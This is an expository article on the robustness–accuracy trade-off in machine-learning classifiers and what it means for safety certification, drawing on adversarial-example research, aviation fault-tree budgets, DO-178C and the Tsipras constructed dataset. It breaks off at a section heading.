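# The robustness–accuracy trade-off in machine learning and what it means for safety certification

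## Accuracy, robustness and two meanings of certification

In machine learning, the robustness–accuracy trade-off means that a model trained to keep the same output under small changes to its input often gets fewer ordinary inputs right. The changes can be deliberate tampering or natural disturbances such as noise, blur and fog. Most of the evidence for the trade-off comes from image recognition.

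The trade-off complicates safety certification because safety engineers usually treat hazards one at a time and add up the residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment. This assumes that treating one hazard doesn't affect the others. In a neural network, the same parameters determine the output for a clear picture and a blurred one, so a change that lowers one risk can raise another. Such risks are called coupled risks. How serious the coupling is depends on the data, the model, and what people mean by "accurate", "robust" and "certified".

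### A classifier and its boundary

A classifier is a function f that assigns each input x to one of a fixed set of classes. For an image classifier, x is a long list of numbers giving the brightness of each colour in each pixel, and the classes might include "pig" and "airliner". To train the model, developers collect correctly labelled images and choose a loss function, which is large when the model's output is far from the label. They then adjust the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, step by step until the average loss over the examples is low. The trained model divides the space of all possible images into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the surface where regions of different classes meet.

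*Lecture 11* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of notes for an MIT course, shows a photograph of a pig with added noise too faint for a person to notice. A neural network classifies the altered image as an airliner. The original photograph lay close to the decision boundary, and the noise moved it across.

Random noise of the same strength rarely has this effect, so the attacker has to compute which way to change each pixel value. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the classic method, which works out whether raising or lowering each value increases the loss, then moves every value by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. This changed the output of GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, and another network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A linear model shows why such small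 changes are enough. If the model's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each change is small, but there may be a hundred thousand of them, and their effects on the score add up, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel.

Whether a change counts as small depends on how it is measured. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that a robustness claim covers, and it means little without the norm. For example, shifting all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by eight brightness steps out of 255 is a change of about 0.03 in ℓ∞ and about 12 in ℓ2.

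### Two kinds of error

The standard error (or standard risk) of a classifier is the probability that it gets a randomly drawn input x, with true label y, wrong:

P( f(x) ≠ y )

Standard accuracy is the rest: in practice, the share of ordinary, unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. The robust error (or robust risk) is the probability that at least one input within the budget comes out wrong:

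P( there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y )

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right under every change within the budget. The definition assumes that these changes don't alter the true label, which is reasonable for faint noise added to a photo of a pig but less so when the budget is large.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts, and the argument needs only a sorting of cases. Either the model gets x wrong as it stands, or it gets x right but some x′ within the budget wrong, or it gets everything within the budget right. No input falls under two of these descriptions. An input that is wrong as it stands also counts towards the robust error, since "no change" is itself a change within the budget. So

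robust error = standard error + boundary error,

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly as they stand but wrongly after some change within the budget. The name fits, because these are the correctly classified inputs that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Take 100 test images. If the model gets 5 wrong as they stand, and a small change can spoil another 40, the robust error is 45 in 100 and the robust accuracy 55%.

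The boundary errors in this sum can fall without the standard errors rising. Suppose the developers retrain the model and the boundary errors fall from 40 to 25. If the standard errors stay at 5, the robust error drops to 30. Zhang and colleagues draw such a case in two dimensions, with two boundaries that both classify every training point correctly, one of which stays further from the points. In a trade-off, the standard errors might instead rise to 13 as the boundary errors fall to 25. The robust error would still improve, to 38, but the model would misclassify 8 more ordinary images.

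Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often harmful changes occur in service, which neither count measures. Let q be the share of inputs that arrive with their worst change already made. The first model then errs on 5 + 40q images in 100 and the retrained one on 13 + 25q, so retraining reduces errors only if q is above 8/15, a little over half. A determined attacker could make q that high, but rain and sensor noise will rarely produce the worst possible change, so a robust error of 45% does not mean that the system will fail 45% of the time.

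Zhang and colleagues also built an example in which accuracy and robustness conflict completely. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has a standard error of zero, but its robust error is 100% because a change of at most ε can move any point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always outputs "positive" has a standard error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because changing the input never changes its output. The example is artificial, since real classes need not lie within the perturbation budget of each other, but it shows that a classifier with lower robust error can be less useful.

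### Training against the worst change

The usual way to reduce boundary errors is adversarial training: training on the worst changes to each example that the developers can find within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

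Here θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the change to the input, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The inner step holds the model fixed and looks for the δ that most increases the loss on one example, as an attacker would. The outer step holds those changes fixed and adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered examples. Training alternates between the two steps on each batch. Ordinary training is the special case ε = 0.

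Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard substitute, projected gradient descent, takes a series of small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. This is good evidence that the search comes close to the worst change within the budget, though they concede that it cannot exclude an isolated, much worse change that the search never reaches. Likewise, when an attack fails in testing, a better one might still succeed, so testing with attacks alone gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy.

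Zhang and colleagues turned their identity into a rival objective, TRADES. Its first term penalises wrong outputs on ordinary inputs, and its second penalises any difference between the output at x and the output at the worst nearby x′. A parameter λ sets the balance between them. In the stripes example, one extreme of λ leads to the perfectly accurate classifier and the other to the constant one. The second term does not use the label, so it rewards consistent outputs whether or not they are correct.

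### Robust in two senses

Machine-learning researchers and aircraft software engineers generally mean different things by robustness. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from Airbus, Thales, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and others, compares the two meanings. Machine-learning researchers generally use the local sense, in which a model is robust if it gives equivalent outputs for similar inputs. In DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a program is robust to the extent that it still works correctly when its inputs or circumstances are abnormal.

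In the software sense of robustness, the important word is "correctly". *DesCert* (2022), a project on designing software for certification, lists the kind of test that DO-178C calls for, such as feeding invalid values to the program's variables or starting the system under abnormal conditions. If an altitude reading is impossible, the correct response may be to reject it and raise a warning, in which case a robust program's output *does* change. The software sense also presupposes a requirement that specifies the correct response. Nobody can write that requirement out in full for a network that recognises pedestrians, which is a large part of why researchers fell back on a property they could state without it.

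A claim of local robustness has to name the inputs and the kind of change it covers. *Safety*, a chapter of Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, points out that any model with a decision boundary has inputs right next to it, so no useful model is robust everywhere. For a road-sign detector, the relevant changes might be tilt, low contrast or rain on the lens, which need not be small in ℓ∞ or ℓ2. The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2, as described in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), separates adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, from corruption robustness, which concerns differences between the data in development and the data in use.

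*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) tries to bring the two traditions together from the engineers' side. It argues that when a small disturbance makes a model fail, the fault lies in an inadequate definition of the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. On this view, the definition should include abnormal inputs from the start, and the model's failure probability should then cover them too, split into failures of robustness and all other failures. This split resembles the identity above but weights abnormal inputs differently. A failure probability counts them as often as they occur, whereas the boundary error counts an image in full if a single harmful change to it exists. For natural disturbances, the failure probability is closer to what a safety assessment needs. The paper leaves the method for measuring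 the robustness portion to future work.

### Certified in two senses

"Certify" also has two meanings. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a model's predicted class does not change within distance r of a given input x. Product certification is a formal finding by an authority or assessor that a product meets the rules that apply to it. It covers the whole product in its intended use. In aviation, much of the evidence is about how the developers worked, and a design assurance level from E to A, the strictest, sets the rigour required. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and concluded that no method yet existed for certifying machine-learning software in this second sense.

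Certificates do supply something that attacks cannot. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the answer is right and a method guarantees that no change within the budget alters it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses this measure, with the qualification that its own guarantees hold with high probability instead of certainty. Since some inputs may be safe without anyone being able to prove it, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, as the survey *SoK* (2020) explains. Suppose that in the example of 100 images an attack finds a harmful change for 36 of the 40 vulnerable ones, and a certification method succeeds on 48 images:

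| Measure | Images that count | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | Right as they stand | 95 |
| Accuracy under one attack | Still right after the attack | 59 |
| Robust accuracy | Right under every change within ε | 55 |
| Certified accuracy | Right, with a guarantee for every change within ε | 48 |

Testers of a real network would know the 95, the 59 and the 48, but they could only place the 55 somewhere between 48 and 59.

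A certificate guarantees that the output will stay the same within a certified distance of the input, but that output may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate gives a distance to the nearest change of class, which is the distance to the nearest *error* only if the present output is right. In their example, a classifier that produces the same class with the same confidence for every input is certified at every point but has low accuracy. The altered pig could also be certified if it lies deep enough inside the airliner region, and the certificate would then guarantee that nearby images are also classified as airliners. This does no harm on a labelled test set, because certified accuracy excludes wrong answers. In service there are no labels, so an operator who sees "certified" next to an output learns only that the output is stable. Cullen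 and colleagues warn of "security theater". That description fits when a user takes the certificate as evidence that the answer is correct, but the certificate still guarantees a stable output against an attacker confined to the certified budget.

A program that applies a theorem about networks also doesn't match it exactly, because the theorem concerns real numbers and computers round them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of one family of certification methods, reports that Tobler and colleagues formally checked a published certifier and found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the certifier declared a model robust on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, but attacks within the same distance succeeded more often than that figure allows.

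Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe, in *On Audit and Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, conclude that certifying a model's robustness has very little to do with certifying software. That is probably an overstatement. Delseny and colleagues list robustness among eight properties they consider necessary, though not sufficient, for certifying a system that contains machine learning. On that view, a robustness certificate is evidence for one of the eight. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a more direct link between robustness and certification, in which an authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and a range of input changes, and the developer uses statistical testing to show that the model stays within these limits. The paper applies this method to an automatic emergency braking system. The authority would first have to set the acceptable probability, and according to the paper,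 no major framework for regulating AI yet quantifies acceptable risk.

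## A conventional aircraft function: adding up the risks that remain

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used probabilities to define acceptable risk for conventional aircraft systems since 1982, when designers were adding more and more functions whose failure could cause a crash. Its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one accepted way for a manufacturer to show that a system is safe enough.

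A stick pusher helps keep an aircraft from stalling. The angle at which a wing meets the air is called the angle of attack, and if it is too steep, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. A stick pusher measures this angle with small vanes on the fuselage and pushes the control column forward to lower the nose if the angle gets too steep. The example below is simplified and its figures are invented, but a real assessment would follow the same steps.

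### Hazards and targets

Two recommended practices set out the steps. ARP4754A covers the development of aircraft systems, and ARP4761 covers methods for assessing their safety. According to Delseny and colleagues, engineers define the functions and assess their hazards before they consider an architecture, because the severity of a failure determines how much redundancy the system needs.

The engineers would ask what happens if the stick pusher doesn't push when the wing is about to stall, and what happens if it pushes when nothing is wrong. If it doesn't push, the pilots lose a safeguard, but they still have a stall warning and can lower the nose themselves, so the engineers might class this failure as hazardous. An unwanted push just after take-off could fly the aircraft into the ground, which is catastrophic.

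The severity class determines how rare the failure has to be and how rigorously the developers have to work. Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics*, give the numerical limits for the two worst classes:

| Severity | Typical effect | How often it may happen | Usual design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
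| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote: below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | Remote | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | D |
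| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E |

The FAA calls a failure "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours accumulates 50 million hours, so at 10⁻⁹ per hour the expected number of such failures is 0.05. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the 10⁻⁹ limit from a target of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours for all systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident and allows each of them a hundredth of the total.

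Engineers must also assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result is not catastrophic. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule behind the guidance, standardised the assessment criteria across systems, including flight controls and engines. Boniol and colleagues describe a stricter practice, in which a function whose loss is classed as catastrophic can be lost only after at least three failures.

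### A budget for one failure

To find out whether an unwanted push is rare enough, engineers draw a fault tree. The unwanted push goes at the top, the events that could cause it go underneath, and each of these branches down to failures of individual parts. Where any one of several events is enough to cause the event above, engineers add the probabilities. Where several events must happen together, they multiply the probabilities, provided the events are independent.

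Suppose the tree has three branches, each requiring two failures on the same one-hour flight. Both vanes could stick at too steep an angle, both halves of the duplicated computer could fail, or the motor that moves the column could start by itself while its cut-off switch is broken. If each vane has a 2 × 10⁻⁵ chance of sticking, the chance that both do is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the other two branches have probabilities of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, just under the limit.

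The engineers then add a cross-check, which compares the vane readings with the airspeed and the aircraft's pitch and blocks the push if they don't fit together. If it catches three out of four double vane failures, the budget changes as follows:

| Cause of an unwanted push | Before (× 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour) | After (× 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Both vanes stick | 4 | 1 |
| Both halves of the computer fail | 3 | 3 |
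| Motor starts and cut-off fails | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 6 |

The residual risk of an unwanted push is now at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. Adding the entries is legitimate because, for any events A, B and C,

P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C).

This holds whether or not the causes are independent. If two causes occur on the same flight, the sum counts that flight twice, so dependence between the causes can only make the sum too high. For example, if the motor branch failed only on flights on which the computer had failed too, the true probability before the cross-check would be 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. However, the bound leaves out any cause that nobody thought to include in the tree.

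Independence does matter *inside* an entry, where the engineers multiplied the probabilities. Suppose that one vane failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both vanes, such as ice. Both vanes then stick with a probability of at least 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the figure in the budget and 200 times the limit for the whole failure condition. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If nobody can show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts the set as a single failure, and a single failure must not be catastrophic. Where engineers can show independence, the parts can have much looser targets. Boniol and colleagues give the example of a system that locates a taxiing aircraft. An undetected wrong position is hazardous, so its limit is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, but two of the system's components each have to meet only 10⁻⁴, provided no common failure can make both wrong.

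The claim that the cross-check lowers the total by 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ also assumes that the computer and motor entries are still 3 and 2 after the change. This is the separability assumption, that treating one cause leaves the others unchanged. If the cross-check overloaded the computer and its entry rose to 7, the total would be 10 × 10⁻¹⁰, worse than before. The inequality would still hold for the new figures, but anyone who kept the old ones would report 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. No theorem guarantees separability, so it has to come from how the system is built, and a neural network's shared parameters give little reason to expect it.

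### Software gets a level instead of a failure rate

The budget has no entry for programming mistakes. Boniol and colleagues explain that safety engineers distinguish random failures, which happen to hardware, from systematic failures, which are software bugs. Vanes, for example, stick at a rate the manufacturer can measure. A line of code that compares the wrong two variables contains the error from the day it is written and gives a wrong result whenever the relevant conditions arise. In the FAA's definitions, such an error may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. The remedy is development assurance, the planned and systematic work of finding and correcting errors in the requirements, design and implementation.

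Because an unwanted push is catastrophic, the engineers assign the stick pusher's software to level A, and DO-178C lists what the software's developers must show. DO-178C does not attach a failure probability to any level, so a safety engineer cannot use the level A assignment to justify entering 10⁻⁹ in the fault tree. Engineers sum probabilities for the system as a whole but deal with the software by accumulating evidence and removing defects.

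The developers begin with high-level requirements, which must state the expected behaviour explicitly and completely. One might read: "Command a push if the angle of attack exceeds 15 degrees for 0.3 seconds while the aircraft is airborne." They refine this into low-level requirements that are close to pseudo-code, write source code from those, and compile it. Reviewers check each stage against the one before. They must also be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) points out that they must be able to trace each line of code back to a requirement that justifies it, too.

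Testers then check every requirement. They might try 14.9 and 15.1 degrees, a spike that lasts only 0.2 seconds, and an invalid reading from one vane. Coverage analysis shows which code these tests never ran. If they missed a branch, either a requirement or test is missing or the code serves no purpose, and the developers have to find out which. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision, such as "airborne", can change the outcome by itself. Lower levels require less. According to *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel), verification at level D consists mainly of testing, with reviews of the requirements and an analysis of test coverage.

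### Why the other entries usually stay put

Safety engineers in other industries also work through hazards one at a time. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), they usually identify the hazards, assess the risk of each, develop safeguards, and specify how to test each safeguard. For conventional systems, they have good reasons to expect that a safeguard against one hazard won't affect the others.

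One of the FAA's principles of fail-safe design is isolation, which means that the failure of one part does not cause the failure of another. The stick pusher's vanes, computer and motor are separate pieces of equipment, and partitioning isolates the programs inside the computer in a similar way. Each program has its own region of memory and share of processor time, so a bug in the program that controls cabin temperature cannot overwrite the stored angle of attack.

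Fixes to conventional code also tend to be local. The cross-check might take fifty new lines, and developers can use the recorded links between requirements and code to find which other lines and tests these affect. They then rerun the old tests (regression testing) to check that what used to work still does. If the code that commands the motor is unchanged, gets the same inputs and passes the same tests, there is little reason to think it has become less safe. Engineers still have to check what the new lines share with the old ones, such as processor time and sensor data.

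### What testing cannot show

Running the finished software until its failure rate is known would take too long to be a practical way of confirming all this. Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the time required in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

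Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by asking what a period without failures entitles anyone to believe. Suppose that a program has run for T hours without failing, and that the observer began by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

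T / (T + t).

Software that has run for 1,000 hours of testing without failing has even odds of running another 1,000 without failing. Establishing even odds of a billion failure-free hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing. Anyone who claims more than the testing supports must have other evidence about the software and must justify that evidence too.

Extrapolating from debugging progress doesn't avoid the need for impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

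Another approach is to borrow a method that works for hardware, by having three teams write the program separately and letting the three versions vote. If each version fails on one execution in a million, and the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution per second, this is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the probability of a system failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 10⁻². John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. As Butler and Finelli report, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The likely reason is that people find the same parts of a problem hard. Like the iced vanes, the versions share a cause of failure, but no device comparable to a heater can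 stop programmers from misunderstanding a specification.

The Knight–Leveson programs were much less reliable than flight software, so their results don't establish how often very good versions fail together. No feasible experiment could establish this either, because if coincident failures occur once in 10 million hours, a test lasting a hundred years will most likely show none.

The general result has exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that software that receives one input a day, where each test takes a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing, though they note that real-time systems are rarely this slow. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that where they can, only following a standard may mean missing chances to reduce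 risk. Ashmore doesn't expect quantification to be practical in every case, or the standards to require it.

A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second is not one of the exceptions. The stick pusher's 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ therefore depends on the assumption that its software contains no error that could cause an unwanted push, and nobody can test that assumption to anything like the same precision. Engineers base it on judgement and experience. Boniol and colleagues observe that the process generally leads to a high level of safety in conventional avionics, and the FAA presents its numbers as a supplement to judgement. It would be unfair to fault a neural network for lacking a demonstrated failure rate of 10⁻⁹ when conventional software has none either. But conventional software does have a specification to check the code against, and parts that engineers can change one at a time.

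### Conventional systems have trade-offs too

The stick pusher also has a trade-off between missed alarms and false alarms. If the engineers lower the threshold from 15 degrees to 13, the system will catch some stalls earlier but will also push more often in turbulence when there is no danger. The cross-check prevents most of the unwanted pushes that stuck vanes would cause, but it will occasionally block a push that the aircraft needs. Suppose the probability of a missing push was 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour and the cross-check adds 2 × 10⁻⁸. The total of 7 × 10⁻⁸ is still below the 10⁻⁷ limit for a hazardous failure, so the engineers can accept the cross-check.

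The car industry has a similar problem. Delseny and colleagues describe a standard, ISO PAS 21448, for driving functions that can cause danger without any component failing. Under this standard, developers aim to reduce the share of situations that end badly while keeping the system reasonably available. Availability matters because an emergency brake that never engaged would avoid braking for shadows but would also fail to prevent collisions.

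So the separability assumption isn't strictly true even here. A defender of the classical method can reply that such conflicts are usually visible in the requirements. The requirements state the 15-degree threshold, so engineers can estimate both error rates for 13, 14 and 15 degrees before anyone changes the code. They can also divide the job between separate parts. One device can shake the control column as a warning at 12 degrees, where a false alarm does little harm, and another can push the column at 15. Each part has its own threshold, severity class and budget, and changing one threshold doesn't change the other.

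This reply works for trade-offs that somebody has written down. It works less well when systems interact in ways that no requirement mentions, for instance because they share a sensor or compete for processor time. According to the FAA, an industry working group raised this problem in 1998 because it was concerned that methods for simple systems might not cover highly integrated ones. Regulators and manufacturers responded with more development assurance and, where necessary, analysis of the whole aircraft. Engineers therefore can't assume separability in conventional systems, but they can investigate it, because they can use the requirements and the boundaries between parts to decide where to look.

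### Proofs for existing code

A proof can cover all of a program's inputs, whereas tests cover only a sample. In formal verification, someone states a property mathematically and proves that the code has it, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. For most software, this long took too much work to be practical. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to change this, since a model's nonsense does no harm as long as the checker rejects it.

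Within a year, the effort required had fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

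The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on *every* input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Such a proof avoids Butler and Finelli's arithmetic because it rules out a class of failures without estimating how often they happen.

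The guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs in a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, and it doesn't show that the libraries have no other bugs (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the technique but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and choosing these well has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. A stick pusher whose software is proven never to crash could still push at 5 degrees if somebody typed the wrong number into the requirement.

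Proving a property of conventional code does not require changing what the code does. Claude patched some of the libraries because it found bugs in them, and those patches changed faulty behaviour. Libraries that needed no patch give the same outputs after the proof as before, so the proof adds assurance without any loss of function.

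## A constructed dataset where accuracy and robustness cannot both be high

A robust classifier may have to ignore information that helps on ordinary inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a dataset where this is unavoidable. Because they chose the probabilities themselves, they could prove a limit that applies to every classifier, regardless of its size or the amount of data available to its developers.

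### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

Each input has d + 1 numerical features and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A classifier that outputs x₁ is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, because the feature's mean is 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, while noise typically moves it by about 1.

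Averaging the weak features changes this, much as a large opinion poll can detect a narrow majority. The average still has mean ηy, but most of the noise cancels, and its standard deviation is only 1/√d, or 0.01 here. In the positive class the average is therefore 0.03, give or take 0.01, and it comes out negative only if it falls three standard deviations below its mean. In general, a classifier that outputs the sign of the average has a standard accuracy of

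Φ(η√d),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is below z. Here that is Φ(3), or 99.87%. Ten thousand features that are almost useless one by one beat the strong feature easily.

### Moving every feature by 0.06

Now suppose an adversary can change each feature by at most ε = 2η = 0.06, a budget in the ℓ∞ norm. If the label is +1, the adversary subtracts 0.06 from every weak feature. Each mean falls from 0.03 to −0.03 and the variance stays at 1, so the weak features have exactly the distribution they normally have in the other class. The averaging classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is still usable, since a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

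| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best possible use of all features | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

The classifier in the third row weights the strong feature and each weak one in proportion to the evidence it provides. With unlimited data, ordinary training should approach this classifier, so a shortage of data does not explain why accurate classifiers are fragile here.

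Random changes of 0.06 mostly cancel out and typically move the average by only 0.0006. But a badly calibrated sensor can cause a harmful shift without an attacker. If it adds 0.06 to every reading, the average in the negative class moves from −0.03 to 0.03, the classifier outputs +1 for nearly every input, and its accuracy falls to about 50%.

The break-even point here is about 4.9%, much lower than in the earlier example of 100 images. When more than that share of inputs have undergone the worst-case change, using the strong feature alone gives fewer errors than using the average.

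### The theorem and its proof

A designer might hope to combine the features more cleverly and get, say, 99% on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this is impossible. For p between 0.5 and 1, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δp / (1 − p)

against an adversary with ε ≥ 2η. (Here δ is an error rate, not a change to the input.)

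The proof uses the fact that a shifted input looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class. Suppose there are 100,000 inputs, and the strong feature matches the label in 95,000 of them and is misleading in the other 5,000. In those 5,000, the weak features point to the opposite class from the strong feature, and the classifier is right only if it follows the weak features.

The adversary then shifts the weak features of the 95,000 inputs so that they point to the wrong class. The strong and weak features now disagree on these inputs too, but here the classifier is right only if it follows the strong feature. It cannot distinguish these inputs from the 5,000 ordinary ones on which the features disagree. If it follows the strong feature in a share u of disagreements, then u is both its error rate on the 5,000 ordinary inputs and its accuracy on the 95,000 shifted ones.

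A classifier with a standard accuracy of 99.87% makes about 135 errors in 100,000 inputs. Even if all of them fall among the 5,000, u is at most 135/5,000, or 2.7%. The classifier then gets at most 2.7% of the 95,000 shifted inputs right, or about 2.6% of the total.

The full proof also covers inputs on which the strong and weak features agree. Let v be the classifier's error rate on these when they are ordinary. By the same reasoning, v is its accuracy on the shifted inputs whose strong feature was misleading from the start. So

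standard error = pv + (1 − p)u ≤ δ,

accuracy after the shift = pu + (1 − p)v ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × [pv + (1 − p)u] ≤ δp / (1 − p).

The first inequality in the second line holds because p is at least one half. The shift is only one of the changes the adversary can make, so the robust accuracy cannot be higher than this.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%. Each percentage point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points. At 95% standard accuracy, the maximum is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

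### What the conflict depends on

The example works only if the weak features predict the label well together, are fragile individually, and add information that no robust feature holds. With only 100 weak features instead of 10,000, averaging them would be right 61.8% of the time, and a classifier would lose little accuracy by ignoring them. With a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the adversary could move the average only from 0.03 to 0.02, and the averaging classifier would keep a robust accuracy of 97.7%. If p were 1, the strong feature would hold all the information, and a classifier could have perfect standard and robust accuracy.

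Ordinary training might not find a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, even when one exists. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset that has such a classifier. Training with any standard loss function leads to an accurate but fragile classifier, and only robust training finds the perfect one. So a fragile model is not evidence that the data rule out a model that is both accurate and robust.

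In the constructed dataset, adversarial training raises robust accuracy but lowers standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers when the weak features are slightly stronger than above (η of at least 4/√d, which would be 0.04) and p is at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both. Under the worst change, a weak feature contributes η − ε on average, which is negative, so adversarial training reduces its weight to zero.

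They found a similar pattern with linear classifiers that tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training ignored all pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by ε. Ordinary training on only the best-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. As they note, some of those weak correlations may be accidents of a limited training set. Ignoring such accidental correlations would not reduce accuracy on new images.

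### Do photographs contain such features?

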